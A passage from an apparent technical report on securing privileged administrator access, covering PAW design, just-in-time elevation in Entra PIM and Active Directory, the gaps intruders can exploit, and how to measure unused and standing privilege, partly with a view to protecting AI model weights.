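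A cloud-hosted PAW is a remote desktop on a cloud provider's servers. Its safety depends mostly on the device the administrator uses to reach it. If that device is an everyday laptop, the PAW is effectively a jump server. With a locked-down terminal, the setup resembles the first arrangement in the Australian ranking, but it also depends on the provider's staff and the company's cloud administrators. If the PAW runs in the same tenant that it administers, whoever controls either one controls the other. This circular dependency doesn't break the clean source principle if everything in it is in Tier 0, but a fault in the tenant could lock administrators out of the machines they need to repair it.

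The last case is easy to overlook because companies usually manage their laptops through a central service that installs software and changes settings, and adding the PAWs to it is convenient. If help-desk staff can install software through that service on every device, they can undo a PAW's restrictions, and the control graph has a path from an ordinary laptop to a help-desk account, then to the management service, the PAW and the directory. ETSI therefore requires companies to manage a PAW's controls only from another PAW, and warns them to plan this carefully so that administrators don't lock themselves out. A company can follow this rule with a separate management service, or with permissions in the shared one that let only Tier 0 administrators change anything on a PAW. With a shared service, the people who assign those permissions also belong in Tier 0.

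### Building a PAW

ETSI's *Privileged Access Workstations; Part 1* (2024) requires a PAW to be a physical device with a hardware root of trust, usually a TPM, a chip that stores keys and helps verify the software that starts the machine. The company must get the operating system from the manufacturer or the software vendor and verify it, for example with a checksum. Microsoft prefers to buy new machines in a known good state and configure them automatically. It doesn't let employees turn a personal device into a PAW.

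The operating system runs only programs on an approved list, often called an allowlist, and logs attempts to run anything else. This makes it much harder for an intruder to run malicious code, though it doesn't help if an approved program has a flaw. Administrators use an ordinary account on the PAW and can't install software or change its protections. ETSI also requires the PAW to have its own credentials, separate from the company's normal login system, so that an intruder who takes over that system doesn't automatically gain access to the PAW.

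A PAW has no email or chat, and no access to document storage that people can reach from outside the PAW network. This removes the usual routes for phishing. Administrators also must not browse the open web on a PAW, but they may still need a browser because they manage many cloud services through websites. Microsoft resolves this by blocking all web addresses except a short approved list.

Administrators still need to bring files such as scripts and logs onto the workstation. ETSI tells companies to block USB drives by default and to build a controlled import and export system for all regular transfers. The workstation's disk is encrypted, and the user enters a PIN or passphrase before the machine starts, which protects the data if someone steals the machine.

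### Connecting and maintaining it

A PAW makes outgoing connections but runs no network service that accepts incoming ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre would let it connect only to a jump server and the systems that maintain the PAW, such as an internal server for software updates. Everyday computers can't connect to the PAW or the jump server. They can still use the administered servers for ordinary business, such as opening a web application, but can't manage them. An intruder who tries to open an administrative session from an everyday computer is therefore easier to notice, because any such attempt is suspicious.

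The agency allows exceptions for companies that administer cloud services. It prefers that they use a jump server only for cloud work, with internet access restricted to the addresses that the work needs. Where that isn't feasible, the PAW can connect directly to those addresses.

Hotel Wi-Fi often makes users log in on a web page before they can go online, which would require an exception to the PAW's network rules. ETSI forbids PAWs from connecting to such pages and suggests using a company phone as a hotspot. The phone handles the login page and relays the PAW's encrypted traffic, but has no other access to the PAW. ETSI also warns against relying on the PAW's proxy settings to restrict internet access, because an attacker can easily defeat them by feeding the machine false network addresses.

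A PAW adds little protection if administrators can also log in from other devices, because a thief with an administrator's password or token could then do the same. The administered systems therefore have to refuse administrative logins from any device except a PAW. Companies usually enforce this by having the identity service check the device before it grants access. The check can confirm that a device is enrolled and has the right settings, but it probably won't detect a hidden program that leaves those settings unchanged.

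PAWs need updates, and a malicious update would expose the most powerful accounts in the company. ETSI requires a separate system for bringing updates in, and recommends installing critical ones within 14 days. Attackers may already be exploiting the flaw during that time, so ETSI also requires other strong protections until the update is installed. The update system controls what runs on the PAW, so it has to be as trustworthy as the PAW.

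Outside contractors who administer a company's systems need the same protection. ETSI considers it safest for the company to give them its own PAWs. A contractor that serves many customers may have to use its own PAWs instead, in which case ETSI requires a penetration test or risk review of those devices. Under ETSI's guidance, the contractor's accounts also stay in the customer's identity service, so the customer can control how and from where the contractor logs in.

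Microsoft tells customers to give administrators a separate account and workstation for mail, documents and browsing, which it calls inconvenient but necessary. The inconvenience is also a security problem, since people who can't do their jobs on a PAW find ways around it. ETSI's *Privileged Access Workstations; Part 3* (2026) therefore warns against a technically "perfect" control that nobody uses. It requires companies to design the system with its users and to study how they actually work instead of relying on the official procedure.

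### National guidance compared

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) introduced its own principles in NCSC's *Privileged access workstations* (2025), a post from March of that year. GSMA's *Mobile Telecom Security Landscape Blog* (2025), from the trade body for mobile operators, lists the eight. An organization should:

- establish a strategy for PAWs
- make the design both usable and secure
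- establish a foundation of trust
- plan for the solution to scale
- reduce the attack surface (the parts an attacker can reach)
- isolate high-risk activity from the PAW
- monitor it
- control the data that enters and leaves it

These are broad principles, and a company could satisfy most of them in several ways. ETSI's three specifications use the NCSC's terms "browse up" and "browse down" and turn much of the same thinking into more detailed requirements that an auditor can check. GSMA adds that UK mobile operators have a stronger reason to comply, because a code of practice linked to national telecoms law has its own detailed PAW requirements.

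The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, sorts administrators into four tiers and requires PAWs only for Tiers 0 and 1, according to its *Privileged Users Security policy*, updated in June 2026. These tiers differ from Microsoft's. DWP's Tier 1 covers critical data and cloud services, Tier 2 covers particular support applications and web servers, and Tier 3 covers limited tasks such as password resets.

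| Source | Who needs a PAW | Physical or virtual |
|---|---|---|
| GSMA, describing the NCSC's principles | Administrators of high-risk systems | Physical |
| ETSI | Most important for access that would be severely damaging if compromised, or that capable attackers are likely to target | Physical |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | People doing privileged work | Physical preferred, with virtual arrangements ranked |
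| DWP | Administrators in Tiers 0 and 1 | Either |
| Microsoft, advising customers | People in roles whose compromise would significantly harm the organization | Separate workstation |

Australia also has the Essential Eight, a government list of baseline measures with three maturity levels. The first level requires separate environments for privileged and ordinary work. The second forbids running the privileged environment as a virtual machine inside an ordinary one, which rules out the arrangement that the secure administration guidance ranks last. Only the third level requires dedicated administrative workstations. DWP bases this requirement on what the administrator controls rather than on the organization's maturity. That fits the clean source principle better, because the principle compares a workstation with the system it administers.

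DWP's approach works only if the lower tiers have no path to the higher ones. The policy forbids Tier 3 staff from resetting the credentials of more powerful accounts, which closes the help-desk path in the earlier example. But DWP's *Security Standard* (2026), the technical document behind the policy, gives triggering the release of new code into a live environment as another example of a Tier 3 power. If someone with that power can also change the code, and the code runs on a server that holds critical data, they effectively have Tier 1 access without a PAW.

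The standard's second weak point is that it requires a jump server for Tiers 2 and 3 but doesn't specify what the administrator uses to reach it. It also requires "browse down" everywhere, meaning that administrators work from a device more trusted than the system they administer. An administrator who reaches a Tier 2 server from an everyday laptop through a jump server therefore seems to meet the jump server requirement but break the browse-down requirement. DWP's policy requires PAWs for all Tier 0 and Tier 1 work, whereas the standard requires them "by default", which suggests some room for exceptions.

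DWP's policy explicitly covers AI systems, including identities that can modify training data or model weights. A department that uses AI to handle benefits may worry most about model tampering, but a company worried about theft would have to add everyone who can read the weights. Weights would probably belong in DWP's Tier 1, as critical business data. ETSI's test leads to the same answer more directly. Under it, access is high-risk if it can expose sensitive data, and another criterion is whether a capable attacker is likely to want it.

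### Microsoft's own workstations

Microsoft says it protects its own administrators with "secure admin workstations." Each administrator gets one laptop, with one virtual machine for administrative work and another for mail, documents and browsing. The underlying system runs only approved programs, and the administrator has no administrative rights over it. The laptop itself gives no access to the systems being managed, so the administrator uses it to connect to a secure server, which connects to an isolated environment that accepts only these workstations. Petri recommends this order.

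Using one laptop with two virtual machines trades some security for convenience. Microsoft tells customers to give administrators separate workstations, but its own staff carry a single device because they have to keep it with them while they work. This arrangement satisfies the clean source principle as long as software in the everyday virtual machine can't break out into the system beneath it.

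Microsoft uses a dedicated manufacturing line for its administrative laptops and tracks each one from the factory to its user. Its engineers review and sign every program and script before it can run on the laptops. When a team adopts them, Microsoft changes its access policy so that the team's administrators can't use their privileges from any other device. Administrators waiting for their own laptop get temporary access to one.

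At Microsoft, a dedicated team supports more than 40,000 administrators around the clock. Some of them may not have had dedicated workstations yet, because Microsoft was still extending the requirement to all its teams. The scale helps explain why Microsoft said it would be very hard to supply workstations to everyone with elevated access. Microsoft also said it struggled to maintain the chain of custody for workstations sent to remote countries. Slow connections were a problem in China and parts of Europe. Early on, the company had to find out which programs administrators were using before it could approve those programs.

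Microsoft cites two outside audits as evidence that the design works. In 2017, the workstation was so locked down that the auditors couldn't run most of their baseline tests, and in 2018 an auditor told the company, "I had no chance". These results are encouraging but limited. The audits were for Cyber Essentials Plus, a British certification that covers basic protection against common attacks, and Microsoft chose which comments to publish. Being unable to run a test is also weaker evidence of security than trying an attack and failing. State operators have far more time than an auditor and can look for a way around the workstation.

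Microsoft was also considering a different approach for developers, because they generally need more flexibility than administrators. A workstation on which engineers review every script in advance is a poor fit for someone who writes and runs new code all day, as many AI researchers do. A company therefore can't simply give these researchers the workstation it designed for its directory administrators.

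### What a PAW leaves open

A PAW protects the route that administrators take, which an intruder may not need. If a server has a flaw that an ordinary user can exploit, an intruder can attack it through the business connections that everyday computers still have. Service accounts are another way in, because programs use them without anyone at a workstation. Microsoft puts attacks on the application and its operating system, hardware and service accounts outside the scope of access control, and tells companies to protect against them separately.

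An intruder who controls an administered system can also attack the PAW. When an administrator connects to a compromised server, the data it sends back could exploit a flaw in the connection program and give the intruder control of the PAW. ETSI suggests placing a jump server between the PAW and a less trusted system to protect the PAW. If an administrator uses the same PAW for a networked system and one with no network connection, the PAW can carry malicious files from one to the other, even if it never connects to both at once.

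Supply-chain attacks can get malicious code onto a PAW inside an approved program, which the allowlist will let run. The network restrictions may still help, because such code usually has to contact its operator for instructions and the PAW blocks most of the internet. But attackers can sometimes send their traffic through a permitted service, such as the cloud platform that the administrator manages. An attacker who tampers with the hardware before delivery may not need to get past the allowlist, which is why Microsoft controls the whole route from factory to user.

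Physical access creates similar risks after delivery. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop that is switched off. It does much less against someone who borrows the laptop for an hour, hides a device in it that records keystrokes, and returns it before the owner notices. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping PAWs in guarded rooms, but this makes urgent work at night harder.

A PAW protects least against a willing insider, who logs in from the approved device with valid permissions. Its blocked USB ports and restricted internet access make it harder to take files out through the PAW, and the logs may reveal the insider later. But an administrator can order a server to copy a file directly to another server without it passing through the PAW. To stop that, the company needs a control on the action itself. DWP requires at least two people to take part in any use of security-critical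 operating system privileges, for example by letting one administrator enable an operation that only another can carry out.

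## Just-in-time access and what it does against an intruder who waits

A dedicated workstation protects an administrator's logins, but the account normally keeps its privileges even when the administrator is off work. With just-in-time access, the administrator requests privileges when a task needs them and loses them after a few hours. This works well against a thief who tries a stolen password once, but much less well against an intruder on the administrator's own computer, who can wait for the next request.

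### Standing, eligible and active privilege

A privilege is active while an account can use it. A standing privilege is always active, whether or not anyone is using it. An eligible account may request a privilege, which is active only during an elevation, the period between the grant and its expiry.

Microsoft's cloud product for just-in-time access is Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM), where "active" has a slightly different meaning. Microsoft defines an active assignment as one that lets the member use a role without doing anything first. The assignment can have an end date or be permanent, and a permanent one is a standing privilege.

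Eligibility can also be permanent. If a company makes all its administrators permanently eligible, they no longer have standing powers, but an attacker who takes over one of their accounts may be able to activate the role or use an activation already under way. SpecterOps therefore treats eligibility as an attack path. In the control graph, an account that can elevate itself into Tier 0 is still in Tier 0, and its owner still needs a PAW.

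### One elevation, step by step

Suppose an administrator needs to change a setting in Entra ID and is eligible for the role that allows it. The steps below follow Microsoft's instructions for administrators and the checks in its *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*.

1. Request: she picks the role and how long she needs it, up to a maximum that the company sets between 1 and 24 hours. She can also ask for the role over only part of the directory.
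2. Fresh authentication: PIM asks her to prove her identity again, for example with a hardware key.
3. Device check: a Conditional Access policy, a rule that Entra ID applies at login, can refuse the request unless it comes from a device that the company manages and that has the right settings.
4. Reason: she types a justification and perhaps the number of a support ticket.
5. Approval: PIM emails everyone on a list of approvers, and the request stays pending until one of them acts, as Practical 365's *Don't Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight* explains.
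6. Grant: PIM adds the role to her account within seconds.
7. Expiry: PIM removes the role when the time runs out, or earlier if she gives it up.
8. Log: the audit log shows who activated which role and when, and PIM can also notify other administrators.

Almost all of the checks are optional, so a company can require every one of them or let an administrator elevate with little more than a click. At Microsoft, elevations normally last four to eight hours. Microsoft gives the example of a thief with an administrator's smartcard and PIN, who would still have to get through the elevation process before the account had any access rights.

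### How systems make access expire

In Active Directory, administrative power mostly comes from group membership, so just-in-time access means joining a group for a limited time. Microsoft's *Privileged Access Management for Active Directory Domain Services* describes a design that uses a separate administrative forest, much like the red forest. An organization using this design removes its administrators from the powerful production groups and creates a "shadow" group in the new forest to match each of those groups. A shadow group carries the identifier of its production group, so production servers give its members the same access. When someone approves a request, a server running Microsoft Identity Manager adds the administrator's separate account to the shadow group with a time limit.

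The original design relied on a service to remove the member afterwards, according to Microsoft's *Raise the bastion forest functional level to use Active Directory PAM features*. If that service stopped, people could presumably stay in the group. Since Windows Server 2016, the directory itself has stored the time limit, and every domain controller ignores an expired membership immediately. A new membership takes longer to work everywhere because it first has to replicate to the other domain controllers.

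Domain controllers also limit the administrator's main Kerberos ticket to the shortest time left on any of their temporary group memberships. In an example based on Microsoft's *What's new in Active Directory Domain Services for Windows Server 2016*, someone with 60 minutes left in one group and 20 in another gets a ticket that lasts 20 minutes. Tickets for individual services should expire no later than the main one. In *Ticket lifetimes > 10 hrs?*, a message to a Kerberos mailing list, Ken quotes the code that enforces this in MIT's version of the protocol.

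As with the red forest, Microsoft now advises against new deployments except on isolated networks, such as those of offline research laboratories.

PIM does the same for cloud services, covering roles in Entra ID, roles over Azure resources such as servers and storage, and group membership. Because a group can hold a powerful role, Microsoft's *Assign eligibility for a group in Privileged Identity Management* recommends requiring approval for groups that people use to elevate into Entra roles.

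Companies that run Linux servers often use short-lived certificates. An engineer proves her identity to a certificate authority, which signs her public key together with her username and an expiry time, perhaps an hour away. The server trusts the authority's signature and accepts her logins until then, so nobody has to remove her access afterwards. The *Well-Architected Framework* from HashiCorp, which sells such tools, recommends a related approach in which a central service generates credentials when someone needs them, so that engineers don't have to manage long-lived ones. The weak point of certificates is the authority's signing key. A thief who copies it can issue certificates for any user, with any expiry time, without making a request.

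### Time, scope and a second person

An administrator with full control of the directory for four hours can do most of the damage that a permanent administrator could. Limiting what administrators can do is a separate control, which Microsoft calls "just enough administration". Its toolkit of that name lets them run only a defined set of commands.

*Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on practices at Google, compares ways to send a new configuration file to web servers to show how much the scope of access matters. If an automated program logs in to each server's ordinary command line, it can also stop the server, replace its software or read its data, and so can anyone who steals the program's credentials. The alternative is a login that runs only one short script, which accepts a file, checks it and restarts the server. A thief with those credentials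 could still send a harmful file, so the authors suggest that a separate system sign the file first.

The narrow login also leaves a better record. A hash of the file identifies exactly what the program sent, while a log entry for an opened command line shows little about what the person did there. A knowledgeable insider can also easily get around many tools that record command-line sessions.

Multi-party authorization makes an action wait until a second authorized person approves it. An attacker must therefore also compromise another person or disguise the action well enough to pass review. The review also catches honest mistakes. Multi-party authorization doesn't by itself limit how long a privilege lasts or what it allows.

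PIM's approval step is a loose form of this, because the approver grants a role that lasts several hours without seeing what the administrator will do with it. Barrett and colleagues note that companies often use approval this way, for instance before someone joins a group with access to production systems. They prefer approval of a single narrow action, because the approver then knows exactly what they are approving.

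### One stolen credential or ten days on the device

If an administrator activates privileged access for four hours twice a week, that access is active for 8 of the week's 168 hours, or about 5%. A thief who tries a stolen credential once, at a random moment, would therefore usually fail to get privileged access.

That figure slightly overstates the protection. If the administrator elevates only during a 40-hour working week, a thief who tries during working hours succeeds 20% of the time. The example also assumes that the elevation request requires something the thief lacks, such as a hardware key, because a thief who could complete the request would not depend on timing.

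Now suppose an intruder stays on the administrator's device for ten working days. Two elevations in a five-day week average 0.4 a day. If they occur independently at a steady rate λ, the probability of at least one in t days is:

P = 1 − e^(−λt) = 1 − e^(−0.4 × 10) ≈ 98%

The average wait is 1/0.4, or 2.5 working days. The wait would certainly end within a week if the administrator elevated every Tuesday and Thursday.

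| Elevations (illustrative) | Share of the week when the power is live | Chance that an intruder meets one in ten working days |
|---|---|---|
| Standing privilege | 100% | 100% |
| Four hours, twice a week | 4.8% | 98% |
| One hour, twice a week | 1.2% | 98% |
| Four hours, once a week | 2.4% | 86% |
| Four hours, once every four weeks | 0.6% | 39% |

The formula doesn't include the length of the access window. Cutting the window from four hours to one reduces a thief's chance of succeeding in a single try by three quarters, but it doesn't help against an intruder who can wait for a window to open. Shorter windows help when the theft is slow. At one gigabit per second, an intruder can copy at most 1.8 terabytes in four hours, though they could copy the rest in the next window.

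Elevating less often helps against both attackers, but most administrators' work requires them to elevate too often for this to be practical. To keep the intruder's chance below 10% over ten working days, an administrator could elevate only about once every 95 working days. A state can also wait longer than ten days. RAND gives its OC4 attackers a year, and over that time the intruder has a 63% chance even if the administrator elevates only once on average.

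### What would stop the waiting intruder

The 98% is only the chance that the intruder encounters an elevation. What the intruder can do with it depends on the administrator's device, what the approver sees, the role's scope and whether access really ends at expiry.

A clean device is the most direct remedy because it leaves the intruder nowhere to wait. The clean source principle already requires one. Microsoft's *CISO series*, a 2018 roadmap, scheduled the first dedicated workstations for the first 30 days and just-in-time access for the next stage. The calculation supports that order for companies worried about patient intruders.

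The company has to check the administrator's device when she uses a role as well as when she requests it. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) doesn't do this by default. Microsoft warns that someone can activate a role on a compliant device, then sign in to the same account on another device and use the role there. A thief with a working login could therefore use the role from another country while the administrator has it active. Preventing this takes a second policy that applies whenever someone signs in with the role active. The policy for the request can't be limited to people who have the role, because the administrator doesn't have it yet when she makes the request.

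Requiring an approver does little against an intruder who waits. The administrator requests access for a legitimate reason, and a careful approver is right to grant it. The intruder then acts while that access is open. To stop this, the approver has to see and approve the sensitive action itself, on a device that the intruder doesn't control.

Barrett and colleagues found a weakness even in approval by a second person. In a large organization, the requester and the approver often use the same centrally managed type of workstation, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise both. Their solution adds a hardened phone. A production system that receives a risky command does not run it without a signed approval from a separate service, which shows the command on the user's phone and waits for the user to accept it. The phone gives administrators a display they can trust even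 if their laptop is compromised.

The person who makes the request also approves it on the phone, so this stops an intruder on the laptop but not a willing insider. Stopping a lone insider requires approval from a second person, who should also use a hardened device. Barrett and colleagues chose the phone partly because they had found a second set of workstations expensive and difficult to maintain. Users wanted similar features on both machines, and the second set suffered once management lost interest. Microsoft's own administrative laptops suggest that a large company can maintain such workstations, at least with a dedicated team.

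A narrow role limits the damage when the other protections fail. If an access window only lets the administrator restart one service, an intruder who waits for that window can only restart that service. Narrow scope also makes approval more useful, because a colleague can judge a request to restart a service but not one for four hours of full control. The most valuable powers to remove from routine roles are changing who has access to what and reading sensitive files in bulk.

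### What survives expiry

PIM removes a role within seconds of its expiry, but access may last longer, depending on how the application works. Microsoft warns that an application that has stored a user's role may continue to let that user in.

Tokens are one reason for the delay. As ERNW explains, a service that receives an access token normally checks the signature and reads the permissions and expiry time from the token itself, without querying Entra ID for changes. These tokens last one hour by default, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*.

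Tokens can last up to 28 hours when both the program and the service support Continuous Access Evaluation. Microsoft argues that this doesn't weaken security, because serious events such as a changed password still end access early. Microsoft's list of those events doesn't include the end of an elevation, and changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) also cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good.

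In the worst case, a service would rely entirely on the role recorded in a 28-hour token that Entra ID issued just before the four-hour window ended. Privileged access would then last almost 32 hours. With two such windows a week, it would be active 38% of the time instead of 5%.

A company can reduce this by revoking all of the account's sessions when each elevation ends. Services that support Continuous Access Evaluation act on the revocation almost immediately, though it can take up to 15 minutes. Tokens for components without that feature remain valid until they expire. Revocation also logs the administrator out of everything else, which is less disruptive if she has a separate account for administration.

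Open connections cause a similar problem in Active Directory. Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for service ticket* explains that servers use a ticket only to authenticate new connections, so the ticket's expiry doesn't interrupt a connection the server has already accepted. An intruder could start copying a large file a minute before the window ends and let the copy run for hours. Short-lived certificates usually have the same gap, because a Linux server normally checks the certificate only at login. To end access on time, the server or the jump server in front of it has to close the session.

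Temporary access occasionally fails to expire. Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management* describes a case in which PIM can't remove a temporary owner of a group until the group has another active owner. After 30 days PIM stops trying, and the temporary owner keeps that ownership.

An intruder can also use the window to create access that does not expire. In Naunheim's "Group Sync" example, the credential that the administrator adds to the application would still work after the role expires. On a server, the intruder could add a login key or schedule a program to run every night. When someone who manages roles elevates, the intruder could give another account a standing role or make it eligible for one. Making an account eligible is less conspicuous because it is routine. A sample record in Microsoft's instructions shows an administrator giving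 themselves almost two years of eligibility for a role.

For a role that allows any of this, just-in-time access in the example delays the intruder by an average of 2.5 working days, after which the intruder has permanent access. The company can respond by alerting on every new credential, account or role assignment created during an elevation, and by requiring separate approval for those actions, even from an administrator who has already elevated. In the Active Directory design, for instance, administrators should join privileged groups only through the request system, so anyone who adds an account directly to a privileged production group stands out.

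### Requests that the intruder makes

An intruder who doesn't want to wait can use the administrator's device to request elevation. The request then comes from the administrator's account and will probably pass the device check.

Requiring fresh authentication at activation may not stop an intruder who waits. According to Microsoft, PIM may not ask for a second factor if the user has already provided one in the same session. A company can require a new login for every activation, but the user then has ten minutes to activate further roles without logging in again. An intruder who has just watched the administrator use her hardware key could activate another role she is eligible for, either in Entra ID or over Azure resources. The company can limit this risk by making each administrator eligible for few roles and requiring approval for the powerful ones.

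The intruder also has to give a reason, but can copy one from an earlier request. PIM doesn't check the ticket number against a ticketing system. At Google, engineers attach a structured reference, such as a bug or customer case number, to sensitive actions, and a program can check whether the reference fits the action. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, the program can verify that the data belongs to the customer who opened the case. A made-up or copied number would often fail this check.

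Approval matters more when an intruder makes the request than when the intruder waits for an administrator to elevate, because a colleague could notice that the administrator has no reason to make it. But approvers get tired, and almost all the requests they see are legitimate. If 50 administrators each elevate twice a week, they make 5,200 requests a year. If an intruder makes one of those, someone who approves every request without reading it will still be right 5,199 times, and colleagues will spend less time waiting. PIM sends each request to all the approvers and needs only one of them to act, so the decision may often fall to the person who reads it least carefully.

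Barrett and colleagues worry more about social pressure. They consider multi-party authorization of little value if engineers don't feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards and having someone independent audit a proportion of approvals.

The approver's account is another target. Microsoft doesn't require approvers to hold any role, so a company might choose a manager who works and reads email on an ordinary laptop. An intruder who controls both that laptop and the administrator's device can request access and approve the request. Everyone who can approve a Tier 0 role therefore belongs in Tier 0.

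### The elevation service as a target

A system that can give any administrator any power is in Tier 0 by definition. *Protecting the Keyboard*, a presentation by the Active Directory consultant Desmond, includes the privileged access system and its administrators among the routes from a compromised laptop to the directory. An intruder who controls that system can remove the approval step, so they don't need to fool an approver.

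Where a PIM role depends on a Conditional Access policy, anyone who manages those policies can weaken the checks or block administrators from elevating, even if their job title doesn't suggest that they control PIM. If no such policy exists, PIM falls back on requiring a second factor. However, Microsoft designed that fallback for configuration mistakes, and it doesn't operate if someone turns the policy off or excludes one user from it. An intruder could therefore exempt a single account, which people are less likely to notice than a change that affects everyone.

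Microsoft's guidance on the Essential Eight includes the Conditional Access and Intune administrators in its minimum list of roles that should require elevation. Intune manages devices and reports whether they comply with the company's settings. These administrators could disable the device check, so leaving them with standing powers would undermine elevation for everyone else.

Administrators also depend on the service to do their jobs, so Microsoft's *High availability and disaster recovery considerations for the bastion environment* treats the equivalent system for Active Directory as critical infrastructure. A company can also lock itself out of PIM even when the service is working. This happens if the top administrators are all eligible but none is active, activation requires approval, and nobody has named an approver, because the default approvers are active administrators of the same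 kind. Companies need an emergency route for such cases, which gives an intruder another way around the checks.

### What a record is worth

Defenders of just-in-time access can accept most of these criticisms and still recommend it. With standing privileges, an intruder can use a stolen administrator account at any hour, and the activity looks like ordinary work. With just-in-time access, Microsoft argues, the intruder must either wait for the administrator to elevate her privileges or start an elevation without her, and starting one increases the chance of detection. The Entra audit log records activations by default, and the administrator might see a notification about a request she never made.

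The chance of detection grows with each false request an intruder makes. If the company notices a fraction d of false requests, it notices at least one of n with probability 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ. In an illustrative case where d is 20%, five requests give about a 67% chance of detection. But an intruder who gets a powerful role on the first request doesn't need to make the other four.

Waiting avoids those extra requests but gives the company time to find the intruder. This delay alone adds little protection, because the administrator will probably elevate before the company discovers the foothold. If the administrator elevates at rate λ and the company discovers footholds at a constant rate h, both per working day, the chance that an elevation comes first is λ/(λ + h). If discovery takes 100 working days on average, that chance is about 98% at 0.4 elevations a day and 83% at one every four weeks.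 To reduce it to 50% at 0.4 elevations a day, the company would have to find intruders within 2.5 working days on average. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders remain undiscovered for years.

A more promising check is to compare what an account does during an access window with the reason given for opening it. If an administrator elevates her access to fix a backup and her account then reads unrelated files, a colleague who knows the work may notice. For this reason, Google usually has teams review their own emergency access, but a central group looks for outside attackers, whose actions might seem only slightly odd to any single team. Any use of the privilege outside a window is also suspicious, whereas a standing privilege can be used legitimately at any time.

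These checks work only if the intruder can't alter the log, so the company has to send it to a system that the elevated role doesn't control. The checks also often happen afterwards, sometimes at a weekly meeting. That is soon enough to remove a planted credential or an unwanted account, but too late to prevent the theft of model weights. An alert therefore has to reach someone who can stop the transfer while it is running.

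## Measuring unused and standing privilege

Narrow roles and short elevations limit an intruder only if the company knows what each account can already do. To find out, it exports a list of all identities, including programs and AI agents, and their groups and roles from each of its systems. It then has to expand these into individual permissions, because groups can contain other groups and many roles use wildcards, short patterns that can stand for hundreds of permissions, such as every action on a storage service. The result is a list of entitlements, each a single permission held by one identity. The company can compare this list with its access logs to see which permissions each identity has used.

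There are three common ways to turn the list into a number:

- The usage share is the number of entitlements that someone used during a period, often 90 days, divided by the number granted.
- The standing count is the number of accounts that hold high privilege all the time. It depends on what the company considers "high".
- The reach count is the number of identities from which some path in the control graph leads to a chosen asset.

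### Five identities and one file

Suppose a small company keeps a sensitive file in cloud storage. Five identities hold 100 entitlements between them.

| Identity | Entitlements | Used in 90 days | Path to the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, administrator | 40 | 10 | Has full control of the storage |
| Ben, engineer | 20 | 8 | Can change the backup program's code |
| Chloe, help desk | 10 | 7 | Can reset Ana's password |
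| Backup program | 10 | 5 | Reads the file every night |
| Old test account | 20 | 0 | None |

The usage share is 30%. If only full administrators count as highly privileged, the standing count is 1. The reach count is 4, because Ben can make the backup program send the file anywhere and Chloe can reset Ana's password and log in as her.

The company then makes three changes in turn. The next table recalculates each measure from the same 90 days of logs.

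| Change | Usage share | Standing count | Reach count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% (30 of 100) | 1 | 4 |
| Delete the old test account | 38% (30 of 80) | 1 | 4 |
| Make Ana's administrative power just-in-time | 38% (30 of 80) | 0 | 4 |
| Remove Ben's right to change the backup code and Chloe's right to reset Ana's password | 36% (28 of 78) | 0 | 2 |

Deleting the old account was worthwhile because an intruder could have used it elsewhere, but it did nothing to protect this file. Just-in-time access brought the standing count to zero, but the reach count stayed at 4 because Ana is still eligible. The last change did the most to protect the file, although it lowered the usage share because Ben and Chloe had been using the rights they lost.

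### What the published usage figures count

Most published figures come from companies that sell tools for finding and removing excess permissions. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) ends with an advertisement for Microsoft's tool, and Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with the security company Cyera, promotes Oso's software. In an academic study, *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed the source code of small cloud programs, without using logs, to work out which permissions each one needs.

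| Source | Sample | What it measured | Share used or needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | More than 500 risk assessments | Cloud permissions that identities used | 1% |
| Oso, 2026 | 2.4 million users of business applications | Kinds of action that users took in 90 days | 4% |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026 | 789 open-source applications on Amazon's cloud, AWS | Permissions that the code needs | 0.35% |

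All three found that most permissions are unnecessary for everyday work, which is probably true of most organizations. The exact percentages are much less informative because they depend heavily on the denominator.

In the academic sample, 184 of the 789 applications granted permissions through wildcards, and those 184 held about 98% of all the permissions in the study. Among the other 605, the excess was 62%. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. Yeboah-Duako and Datta also report that only 47.7% of the applications had any excess at all, so even with an overall excess of 99.65%, about half the applications had nothing to remove. (They say elsewhere that only 26% had permissions closely matching their needs, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

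Microsoft's 1% has a similar explanation. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 possible permissions and classified over half of all identities as "super admins", which hold all of them. A super admin who used 400 different permissions in a quarter would have used only 1%. Cluley's *The hidden danger to zero trust*, a post sponsored by the security company Sysdig, gives Sysdig's figure for the same year as 10% for non-administrators.

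Inactive users also lower the average share of permissions used. Over 60% of the identities in Microsoft's sample had used no permissions for 90 days. According to Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, only 4 in 100 workers take any action in most applications, and those active workers use 17% of their permissions. A company could therefore greatly raise its usage share by closing idle accounts, without changing what any active employee can do.

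Counting the kinds of action an account uses can obscure how much data it can reach. In one of Oso's examples, a sales manager has eight permissions, and over 90 days she views 15 of 500 sales records and edits 3 of them. She has used two of her eight permissions, or 25%, but opened only 3% of the records. For a company worried about theft, the share of records opened matters more, because an intruder with her account can also read the other 485.

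The choice of sample adds another bias. A company that buys a permissions tool or agrees to a risk assessment may already suspect it has a problem. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found at least one exploitable attack path in 58% of organizations. Among customers testing a new Microsoft product that looks for such paths, 88% had one leading to a critical asset. The new product may examine more kinds of system, so sampling might explain only part of the gap. Sampling long-standing customers can have the opposite effect, since they have had time to clean up.

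### Standing privilege and paths in practice

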